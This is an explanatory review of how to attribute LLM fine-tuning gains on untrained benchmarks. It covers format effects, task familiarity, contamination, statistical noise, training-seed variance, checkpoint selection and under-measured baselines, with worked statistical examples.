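# Attributing out-of-distribution benchmark gains after fine-tuning to their real causes

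## What counts as a gain on an untrained benchmark, and what can cause one?

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on logic puzzles alone, then tested it on olympiad-level mathematics. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 36% of the problems, up from 16% before the puzzle training.

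Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It often raises scores on tests it did not target. The model may have learned something general, which is how researchers usually interpret the rise. But the rise can also come from answers that are easier for a grading program to read, practice with multiple-choice questions, test questions that got into the training data, or luck. Researchers cannot identify the cause from the score alone.

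A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. Here, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Many papers reserve the term for a model that has had no fine-tuning at all, but the base model in the puzzle study had already learned to follow instructions. The gain is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's score on the same benchmark. An untrained benchmark is one whose task or domain the fine-tuning did not target.

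Two kinds of fine-tuning are common in this literature. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks each one, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The puzzle study used SFT and then RLVR.

Scores are reported as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The choice of k matters a good deal because a model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts almost always fails it at pass@1 but has about a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. In the puzzle study, pass@32 rose by 20 points while pass@1 rose from 1.5% to 3.2%.

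RLVR commonly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers (64 in that paper), and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token (a word or word fragment) gets its answer's number, and the update makes tokens with positive numbers more likely and tokens with negative numbers less likely. Clipping limits the update by removing the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction in the rewarded direction. When all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong,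 every number is zero and the rewards for that question contribute nothing to the update.

### Three senses of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers call a test out-of-distribution, or out-of-domain, when it differs from the training data, but they disagree about how large the difference has to be. The term covers new questions from a task the model trained on, a familiar task in a new format, and a new domain.

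*DeepSeekMath* is an early example of using "out-of-domain" loosely. Its reinforcement learning used English mathematics problems from two datasets, and it counted every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including mathematics problems in Chinese. Scores on the two Chinese benchmarks rose from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. These are gains across languages within one subject, so they give little reason to expect gains in law or medicine.

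Some studies test the different senses of "out-of-distribution" separately. *RankAlign* (2025) reports separate tests for new tasks, new words and new prompt formats. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) makes the distinction with single letters. For a model trained on the string APPL, PALP is a new arrangement of known letters, while APPY contains a letter that was not in the training string. Success at one distance from the training data does not establish success at a greater distance. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned the intended strategy on the trained task but fell back on a brittle substitute in other domains.

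The same fine-tuning can appear to help or harm a model outside the training domain, depending on which benchmarks are chosen. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on mathematics only. The SFT version, which was trained to imitate long worked solutions, improved its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 27.7% to 49.8%. Its average also rose from 30.2% to 45.3% on four other reasoning benchmarks, but fell from 45.7% to 21.1% on four tests of conversation, instruction-following and similar skills.

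Nearly all of the 15-point average rise in the middle figure comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%, while the coding and medical scores fell. Two other versions of the model, one trained by reinforcement learning, scored 69.3% and 65.4% on ACPBench. Since the three scores are so close despite the different training, the most likely explanation may be something all three kinds of training provided, such as answers in a readable form, and mathematics may have had little to do with it.

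Format and domain also tend to change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, a model may be trained on free-form mathematics and tested on multiple-choice general knowledge. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied gains on benchmarks that were both multiple-choice and outside mathematics, and could not tell from the data which property mattered.

A language model's original training covers so much text that nobody can say with confidence what lies outside it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on clean children's stories and then giving it misspelled words. No such guarantee exists for a commercial-scale model, so an "untrained" benchmark can only mean one that the fine-tuning did not target.

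### The candidate causes and what each predicts

Several causes can produce the same rise in a score. Each should also have an effect that the others don't have, or have in a different form, which makes the causes testable.

| Candidate cause | What changed in the model | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred skill | It solves problems better | The gain holds on newly written questions in any format, and is largest where the questions need the trained skill |
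| Format effect | It writes answers where the grader looks | The gain vanishes when one tolerant grader re-reads both models' stored answers |
| Task familiarity | It has had practice with this kind of task | The gain vanishes once both models get the same ample practice |
| Answer bias | It favours certain answers | Accuracy rises where the favoured answer is correct and falls where it is not |
| Contamination | It has met the test questions or their equivalents | The gain is confined to those questions and is absent from questions written later |
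| Noise | Nothing systematic | The gain changes size or sign with a new training seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) or a new sample of questions |
| More tokens per answer | It writes longer, or has more room to finish | The gain shrinks or disappears when both models spend equal tokens or have ample room |

The format effect can be very large. On one question about average speed, Lyu found that the base model and the RLVR model both answered correctly, but the base model named option B in its final sentence, while the RLVR model put the letter B in the box that mathematics papers use for final answers. A grading program that checked only the box missed the base model's answer. Across 500 such science questions, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points, while one that accepted either form measured 9.8 points on the same outputs. Across four pairs of released 7-billion-parameter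 models, accepting either form removed 82% of the multiple-choice gain outside mathematics. It removed almost none on a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, so the 82% figure can't serve as a fixed correction for other results.

Task familiarity is easy to confuse with contamination, since both prepare a model for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, separated them by rewording two benchmarks. When models had to complete a sentence, newer and older models trained with equal compute scored about the same. When the same questions appeared as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by about 12 points. Memorised questions should have helped in both versions, so the lead suggests practice with lettered options, which helps only in the multiple-choice version.

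Answer bias can raise a model's score on a yes/no test. If 60% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 60% whatever the questions are, compared with 50% for a model that guesses at random.

Gains can come with longer or shorter responses, which is why the table specifies equal tokens or ample room. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), methods that shortened the model's responses left it below the base model on untrained tasks, while the method with the largest gain, 4.2 points, produced responses 1.6 times as long. This is a correlation across a handful of methods, and longer responses could as easily be a result of better reasoning as a cause of it. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. After training on games, a model's answers to reasoning problems shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 on average, and its accuracy rose. Accuracy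 may have risen partly because the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%.

A prediction helps identify the cause of a gain only if the rival explanations predict different results. *How2Everything* (2026), which trained models to write how-to instructions, tested whether the gain came merely from complying with a format. If it did, the same fine-tuning should work about as well on versions of the model with less pretraining. Instead, the gains from reinforcement learning grew substantially with more pretraining. This is evidence against an easily learned format, but it fits equally well with a skill that fine-tuning taught and with one that pretraining had already put in place.

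### Attribution as a counterfactual

Attributing a gain to one ingredient means determining what the score would have been without that ingredient and with everything else unchanged. If *S*(all) is the score after the full fine-tuning and *S*(all but *c*) is the score after a run that lacks only ingredient *c*, then the effect of *c* is *S*(all) − *S*(all but *c*).

A before-and-after comparison gives *S*(all) − *S*(none), which removes every ingredient at once: the subject matter, the answer format, the longer responses, the reward and the particular random seed. The two differences agree when *c* is the only ingredient that matters, but the comparison alone can't show whether it is. Some of the missing scores are easy to get because the ingredient is part of the evaluation. For example, anyone with the stored answers can re-score them with another grader. If the ingredient is part of the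 training, getting the score requires training another model.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, at equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 17 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They suspected the cause was practice with the test tasks during pretraining, which developers seldom disclose. So they fine-tuned all 53 models on the same large set of practice data. In the notation of causal inference, this is do(*T* = *t*), which sets the amount of task practice *T* to the same value for every model. The gaps shrank to half a point on MMLU and a tenth of a point on GSM8K. Attributing the gaps to practice assumes that practice saturates, so that models with a head start end up level with the rest. The researchers checked this and found that the last fifth to quarter of the fine-tuning steps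 changed scores very little.

Even a clean counterfactual may not divide a gain into unique shares, because ingredients interact and the percentage credited to each cause depends on what the researcher held fixed. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, writes accuracy under a token limit as the share of answers the model finishes times the share of finished answers that are correct. Suppose a base model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. Training raises these figures to 80% and 75%, for a score of 60%. If finishing improves first, it contributes 18 points and correctness contributes 12. If correctness improves first, finishing contributes 22.5 points and correctness 7.5. Yang explicitly uses the second order.

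### Drawing out an ability and teaching one

If the model still solves more problems after other causes are ruled out, it may have learned something new, or the training may have drawn out an ability that the base model already had but seldom used. The behaviour has changed and users benefit in both cases, but showing that puzzles taught the model mathematics requires different evidence from showing that they made it use mathematics it already knew.

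Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy cannot separate the two, since a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score and both can rise with training. They propose to measure how much predictive information the training wrote into the model:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term is the total of how badly the model predicted each of the n training answers just before learning from it. The second term is how badly the finished model would predict n fresh answers. The difference is the amount of information the model absorbed, in bits. The framework covers learning from labelled examples and is illustrated with toy models, so it is more useful for clarifying the distinction than for settling any case of RLVR.

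A direct way to test whether fine-tuning created an ability is to look for it in the base model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, left the weights of Olmo-3-7B unchanged and fixed only the first two tokens of its answer, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. In the researchers' own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Longer answers alone don't explain the gain, because some other openings produced answers twice as long and scored below the untouched model. For this model and benchmark, the base model already had most of the ability that training appeared to teach.

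*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a dispute over whether RLVR ever goes further. Yang compared 20 released models with their starting points and counted problems that one model solved and the other got wrong in all eight tries. Chance alone can produce such cases, because a model that solves a problem once in twenty tries on average will still fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. Yang therefore subtracted the percentage of problems that only the base model solved from the percentage that only the trained model solved. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four physics and mathematics sets. All 20 models had started from versions that already wrote long chains of reasoning, so RLVR may have had less left to teach them.

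By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training. Chance could also explain part of this result. Chance is a weaker objection to the paper's second experiment, in which training only on questions the model had failed in all eight tries raised pass@256 above the base model's score on whole benchmarks. Still, a base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will fail all 256 tries about 77% of the time, so failure in any fixed number of attempts is evidence that an ability is rare, but weaker evidence that it is missing.

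## Is the gain larger than the noise?

A model can score several points higher after fine-tuning even if it has not improved, so researchers have to rule out luck before they look for another cause. Scores can vary by luck for four reasons. A benchmark contains one particular set of questions, and another equally good set would give a different score. The model samples its answers at random, so its score changes between runs of the same test. Retraining with a new seed produces a different model. The same model can also score differently on another computer or under another evaluation program.

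Collecting more answers to each question reduces the noise from randomness in the answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. A second training run might also have given a different result, which can't be checked by adding answers or questions.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The true score is what the model would get on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. When each answer is simply right or wrong,

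SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. AIME'24, a set of questions from an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. At a score of 50% the standard error is about 9 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 32% to 68%. With 500 questions the standard error is 2.2 points.

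Many researchers sample several answers to each question and average the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance this removes from the variance it leaves:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

Averaging K answers per question divides only the second term by K. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Unlimited sampling would then remove only two-thirds of the variance, and on 30 questions the standard error would fall from 9.1 points to no lower than 5.3.

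The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose the base model scores 48% on a 500-question benchmark and the fine-tuned model scores 52%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.23 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.23² + 2.23²), or about 3.2 points. The gain would then be only 1.3 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, which chance alone exceeds 5% of the time.

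But both models answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 45 questions went from wrong to right, 25 went from right to wrong, and 430 did not change. Scoring these as +1, −1 and 0 gives an average of 0.04, which is the same 4.0-point gain. Its standard error is

√(((45 + 25)/500 − 0.04²)/500) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points. The gain is now 2.4 standard errors and clears the threshold.

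The sign test and the bootstrap are other ways to run a paired test. The sign test ignores the unchanged questions and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split the other 70 at least as unevenly as 45 to 25, which is about 2%. The bootstrap samples 500 questions from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain. The spread of the gains over thousands of these samples estimates the standard error. Each sampled question has to include both models' results, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

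Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model). One run scored higher than the other at every step on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. This consistent lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because every step used the same 500 tasks, and a set that happened to favor one run would have raised its score each time. An unpaired bootstrap could not separate the runs. A paired bootstrap put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

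Even paired tests need many questions to detect small gains. Miller calculates that 969 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain when answer sampling adds no noise. That figure takes the variance of the per-question difference as 1/9, but Miller's stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. With one sampled answer per question from each model, the requirement rises to about 3,600.

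These calculations compare two fixed models. Suppose that retraining with new seeds would move the fine-tuned model's score by a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard error is √(1.7² + 2²), or about 2.6 points. The 4.0-point gain is then 1.5 standard errors and falls below the threshold, which rises to 5.1 points. The 1.7-point error is the right one for deciding whether this particular model beats its base. But a claim that training on puzzles improves mathematics is about the training recipe, so it needs the 2.6-point error, which includes variation between seeds.

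### What remained of published reasoning gains

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much evaluation choices alone can change a score. They ran nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the seed for answer sampling, and then varied other settings. Most of these models had been trained on mathematics, so the benchmarks were not out-of-distribution for them, but the same noise affects out-of-distribution benchmarks.

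| What changed | Largest reported movement |
|---|---|
| Answer-sampling seed | 15 points on AIME'24, 13 on the 40-question AMC'23 |
| Temperature, which sets how random each token choice is | 15 points |
| Top_p, which sets how many unlikely tokens the model may choose | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 6 for a 7-billion one, both on AIME'24 |
| Evaluation program | 4.5 points for one model, none for another, both on AIME'24 |

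The paper describes the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independently sampled answers is at most 9.1 points, so the 15 can't be a standard deviation there. It makes more sense as the gap between the lowest and highest scores.

The score changes in the table also overlap, because the cluster comparison used averages over several runs that still contain answer-sampling noise. If each cluster's score averaged ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five clusters would differ by about 4 points by chance. Hardware may therefore account for only part of the 8 points.

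The researchers then re-tested published models under one set-up, with ten runs on each AIME and AMC benchmark and three on the others. They chose the best sampling settings for each model, including the starting models, because an under-measured baseline inflates the gain. Some of the average scores were:

| Starting model and trained version | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B to Open-RS1 (reinforcement learning) | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
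| R1-Distill-1.5B to FastCuRL (reinforcement learning) | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B to DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Oat-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to OpenThinker (SFT) | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in any of the three Open-RS models, which had been reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. R1-Distill-1.5B is a small model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Among the versions of it further trained with reinforcement learning, they judged only DeepScaleR's gains robust. Reinforcement learning helped more in models without that earlier training. Oat-Zero's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is far outside the noise, but almost none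 of its AIME'24 gain appeared on AIME'25. The SFT gains generally held up on both exams.

The paper's test of the published gains is too strict in one respect. Its opening figure compares average improvements with the spread of single runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. FastCuRL's 4.7-point gain on AIME'25 has a standard error of about 2.0 points from answer sampling, so it would pass the usual significance threshold, although the paper reports it as not significant. The test is too lenient in other respects. The reported spread omits the variation due to the choice of 30 questions, and it also omits training-seed noise because it comes from repeated tests of one released model per method.

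### How much the training seed can matter

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) were teaching large models to reason in Greek. Because accuracy would not rise, they spent several weeks building new training sets before measuring the training-seed noise they had overlooked. They then trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the adapter. The adapter is a small set of added weights, and these were the only weights trained. The test questions stayed the same and the models answered without random sampling, so any difference had to come from training.

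The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. The researchers put the sampling error for a test of that size at ±3.4 points and describe training noise as about twice as large. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across the three models is closer to 2.5 times that.

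The low score was partly a format failure. In that run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and its logic score fell from about 55% to 35.6%. Noise and format can therefore both explain the same score, since an unlucky seed can produce a model that answers in the wrong form.

Every accuracy difference the researchers had been interpreting from single runs was smaller than 7.7 points. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting the largest of these differences, 6.3 points, and about 40 per recipe for a difference of 3.2 points.

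One effect appeared larger than the noise when the researchers pooled the scores of 15 separately trained models. Six had trained only on examples with written-out reasoning, and they averaged 73.6%. The other nine had trained on such examples first, then had a second phase that included ordinary conversations, and they averaged 66.7%. There are 5,005 ways to divide 15 scores into groups of six and nine, and only about 0.08% of them give a gap as large as the observed one. However, the training data also varied between runs. When the researchers compared only runs that shared a version of the data, just 16 divisions were possible and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.125). Even if the effect is real, at least part of it comes from format, because the models with the second phase omitted the answer line much more often.

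Three runs are too few to establish how large training-seed noise is in general. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, though even the lower end is above the 1.7 points from question sampling. The models were also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A new seed may change which parts get trained, and the researchers did not test an ordinary dense model.

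Dense models can vary a good deal too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 after fine-tuning on the same data with different seeds. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a second fine-tuning seed moved average scores on a set of language-understanding tasks by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, but this was enough to swap the ranking of two of the three models compared, which were less than 0.1 points apart. Wang found that the effect depends on the benchmark, with pairs of seeds differing significantly more often than chance predicts on one and less often on another.

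### Gains that come from choosing the best result

Fine-tuning usually saves many checkpoints, and reporting only the best one makes noise look like a gain. If ten checkpoints have the same true score and independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will score about 3 points too high on average. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real inflation is usually smaller. But the base model has only one version to test, so picking the best checkpoint biases the comparison towards the fine-tuned model.

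*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) recalculates the results of 24 training set-ups under different rules for choosing a checkpoint. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the average by 0.5 points over choosing one checkpoint for all of them, and by 1.7 to 2.0 points over stopping every run at the same fixed point. Some of the larger gain may be real, since a fixed stopping point can be too early or too late for a particular run. Several differences of less than a point between methods reversed when the rule changed.

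The choice of checkpoint matters more on small benchmarks. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one set of experiments, its selection method beat the alternatives on AMC'23 by 2.5 to 5 points, which is one or two questions out of 40.

Choosing among benchmarks has the same effect. If fine-tuning changes nothing and a researcher tests 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 40% chance that at least one will rise by more than 1.96 standard errors. If the researcher then averages only the benchmarks that rose, and each has a standard error of 2.6 points, the expected average gain is about 2 points, all of it noise. Untrained benchmarks are especially likely to mislead in this way because there are many to choose from and often no prediction about which should improve.

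### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to reduce seed noise is to train with several seeds and average the results. In the 500-question example, averaging four seeds would cut the seed's contribution from 2 points to 1 and the combined error from 2.6 points to 1.9. A 4.0-point average gain would then be just above the threshold. Repeated training takes a lot of compute for large models. One reinforcement-learning run in the Greek study took about 78 GPU-hours, so running 11 seeds for each of two such recipes would take about 1,700 GPU-hours.

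*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes an estimate for large models that needs less compute, based on how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run. But a run that went wrong early may have steady scores at the end, so this method could miss a failure like the 68.7% run. Skipping the repeats can also make useless changes look like improvements. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an experiment that ran unchanged training code 693 times and estimated that a one-seed check would credit about one useless change in seven.

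Another check is to test the same model twice, which needs no extra training. Any difference between the two results must be noise, because the model is the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind. Such a test doesn't, however, measure how much results vary with the training seed.

When a model is tested on many benchmarks, the simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With ten benchmarks, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors, so the gain measured on 500 questions would fall short even before adding seed noise. Keeping the same chance of detecting a real gain would take about 70% more questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims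 about their ranking hold up only with both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does these calculations, so the main added work is collecting more questions.

Researchers can avoid selection effects by choosing the checkpoint on separate data. *AIPO* (2026), which introduces a reinforcement-learning method, sets aside part of the training data, tests every method on it every ten steps, including the baselines, and keeps each method's best-scoring checkpoint. *PragReST* (2026) chooses its checkpoint using newly generated questions that share no items with its benchmarks. A checkpoint chosen on separate data may not be the best one, however. In one set of experiments in the checkpoint-selection paper, choosing by reward on validation data never gave the top result in 12 comparisons.

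Researchers can also fix the rules for interpreting a result before they see it. Before their reinforcement-learning experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos decided to treat any accuracy change within 7.7 points as noise. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2%, so they did not claim a gain. That does not mean the gain was zero. In the 500-question example with seed noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9. To conclude that fine-tuning made no important difference, a researcher would have to set in advance the largest difference that counts as unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

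## Did the model learn the skill or only how the test wants to be answered?

Once a gain is known to be larger than the noise, the easiest way to investigate it is to retest the base model with a better prompt, a higher token limit or a more tolerant parser (the part of the grading program that finds the answer in the text). Fine-tuning usually trains a model on a prompt and answer format much like the benchmark's, while the base model is seeing both for the first time. If the new settings bring the base model's score close to the fine-tuned model's, as they may, then most of the gain could have been achieved without training.

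### Measuring the base model again

The best settings differ from model to model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested their models on the same questions with a mathematics prompt inside the model's chat template (the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply), with the template alone, and as bare text. Instruction-tuned models did best with the full prompt and lost accuracy on bare text, whereas base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better on bare text. Giving both models in a comparison the same prompt can therefore favour either one.

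Token limits and sampling settings also affect scores. Lower limits reduced scores by cutting answers off before they reached a result, and higher temperatures tended to raise average accuracy but make it less stable. For AIME'24, Oat-Zero's developers took one answer per question, with no randomness and a limit of 3,000 tokens, while DeepScaleR's developers averaged 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who tuned these settings for each model, recommend keeping them fixed across benchmarks and using a parser that recognises equivalent expressions, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.

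A researcher who tries ten prompts on the base model and keeps the best test score inflates the baseline, just as choosing the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the fine-tuned model's score. Researchers can avoid this by choosing settings on separate questions and trying the same number for each model.

Even a careful evaluation can underestimate a base model's ability. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 3.3% on MATH-500, while the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. Some of that difference must reflect ability. But MATH-500 includes easy problems, so a score this close to zero suggests that many of the base model's answers were unfinished or unreadable.

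In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baselines in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. One paper trained on a single example, and three rewarded the model for its own confidence. They compared each paper's base-model score with the one published by the model's developer or by Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose study Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the papers reported a baseline that was far too low, and in several the trained model scored below the properly measured base model. The baselines were probably low because of poor answer formats and parsers, the wrong temperature, short token limits and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

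Some of these comparisons are between a base model given worked examples and a trained model given none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this is not entirely fair, but argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in a prompt. This is a good argument against claims of new reasoning ability, but it matters less to a user who wants a model that answers well without examples.

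*Spurious Rewards* (2025), one of the seven papers, shows how much the baseline can matter. It reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, even when the rewards were random. Hochlehnert and colleagues put the same base model at 64.3%. Against that baseline the gain is 6.5 points, and the other 14.9 points, about 70% of the original gain, may be baseline error. With rewards for correct answers, the paper reported a gain of 28.8 points, which the same correction reduces to 13.9. A summary of the paper by the research team at Graphcore, a chip company, gives the same two baselines and notes that some of the gain remains after the correction.

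The subtraction assumes that better settings would not have changed the trained model's score. A commenter under the post by Chandak and colleagues objected that a better evaluation might add 15 points to every model's score, which would leave the gain unchanged. The commenter also found a base model score of 49% plausible, because Qwen's report gives that model only 55.4% with four worked examples.

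The authors replied that the 55.4% refers to the full MATH test set, not the 500-question subset. On the subset, *Absolute Zero* had reported 64.8% for the model and *SimpleRL-Zoo* had reported 63.6%. The authors agreed that someone should re-run all the models in the same set-up, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights had not been released. Their main point was that if a change of settings can raise accuracy, a similar rise after reinforcement learning is weak evidence of better reasoning. The commenter settled on the narrower conclusion that the papers give too little evidence for confidence in their claims, not that the claims are false.

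The objection can be partly tested, because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured three other trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the same set-up as the base model. SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero scored 76.9%, 76.5% and 79.4%, gains of 12 to 15 points over the base model. The *Spurious Rewards* model trained on correct answers had scored 78.2% in its own paper's set-up, which is within the same range. If better settings added 15 points to every model's score, that model would reach 93%, ten points above the developer's instruction-tuned version. The poor settings seem more likely to have hurt mainly the base model. The question remains open for the model trained on random rewards, because nobody in this exchange had measured it under the better settings.

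### Separating readable answers from correct ones

A researcher who has both models' stored answers can estimate how much of a gain comes from readability. If the grader marks every unreadable answer wrong, then

score = share of valid outputs × accuracy among valid outputs

where an output is valid if the grader can extract an answer from it. Yang's split of accuracy into finishing and correctness applies the same identity to token limits.

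Suppose the base model gives valid outputs on 80% of questions and gets 50% of those right, for a score of 40%. After fine-tuning, all outputs are valid and 52% are right, for a score of 52%. If we count the change in validity first, it accounts for 10 of the 12 points (0.20 × 0.50) and accuracy accounts for the other 2. If we count accuracy first, it accounts for 1.6 points and validity for 10.4. Either way, most of the apparent improvement in problem-solving comes from answers that the grader can now read.

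That reading assumes that the base model would have done equally well on the questions where it gave no valid output. It may have done worse, because a model is more likely to ramble, run out of tokens or miss the requested format on a hard question. Out of 100 questions, the base model has 40 right answers and 20 unreadable ones. If it would have solved only 2 of those 20, its corrected score is 42%, and fine-tuning really improved the model by 10 points. If it would have solved 18, its corrected score is 58%, and fine-tuning made the model worse. The identity alone only places the corrected score between 40% and 60%.

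To narrow this range, the researcher has to get answers to the missing questions. They can resample the base model on each one until it produces a readable answer, or use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would lead outside the permitted answers. Constrained decoding suits tests with a short list of labels better than free-form mathematics.

### A baseline that only guesses

Researchers faced this problem before reasoning models existed. Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks, each with a written description, and around 2022 it brought large gains on tasks outside the training set. The usual explanation was that models had learned to follow instructions. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) tested this explanation with a baseline that picked at random from the permitted labels, regardless of the question.

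One experiment used a 770-million-parameter T5 model and a collection of more than 800 English tasks. On classification tasks outside the training set, the untuned model scored 12.8%. Instruction tuning with a single example per training task raised this to 43%, but random guessing among the permitted labels scored 42.6%. The share of answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%.

Only a permitted label can match the answer key, so dividing the score by the share of valid answers gives the accuracy among valid answers. That accuracy was about 47% for the untuned model (12.8/27) and about 44% for the tuned model (43/97), so the score rose because the tuned model gave valid answers more often. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52%, about 9 points above guessing, so longer training did teach the model something beyond the list of labels.

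Kung and Peng also trained models on altered instructions. In one version, they cut each classification task's description down to its list of labels and removed the descriptions of other tasks entirely. In another, they kept the descriptions but used examples with wrong answers. Models trained on the shortened descriptions did almost as well as models trained on the originals. The wrong examples did not noticeably hurt performance with up to 50 training examples per task, and hurt it slightly at 200. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The guessing baseline works only for tasks whose answers come from a fixed list.

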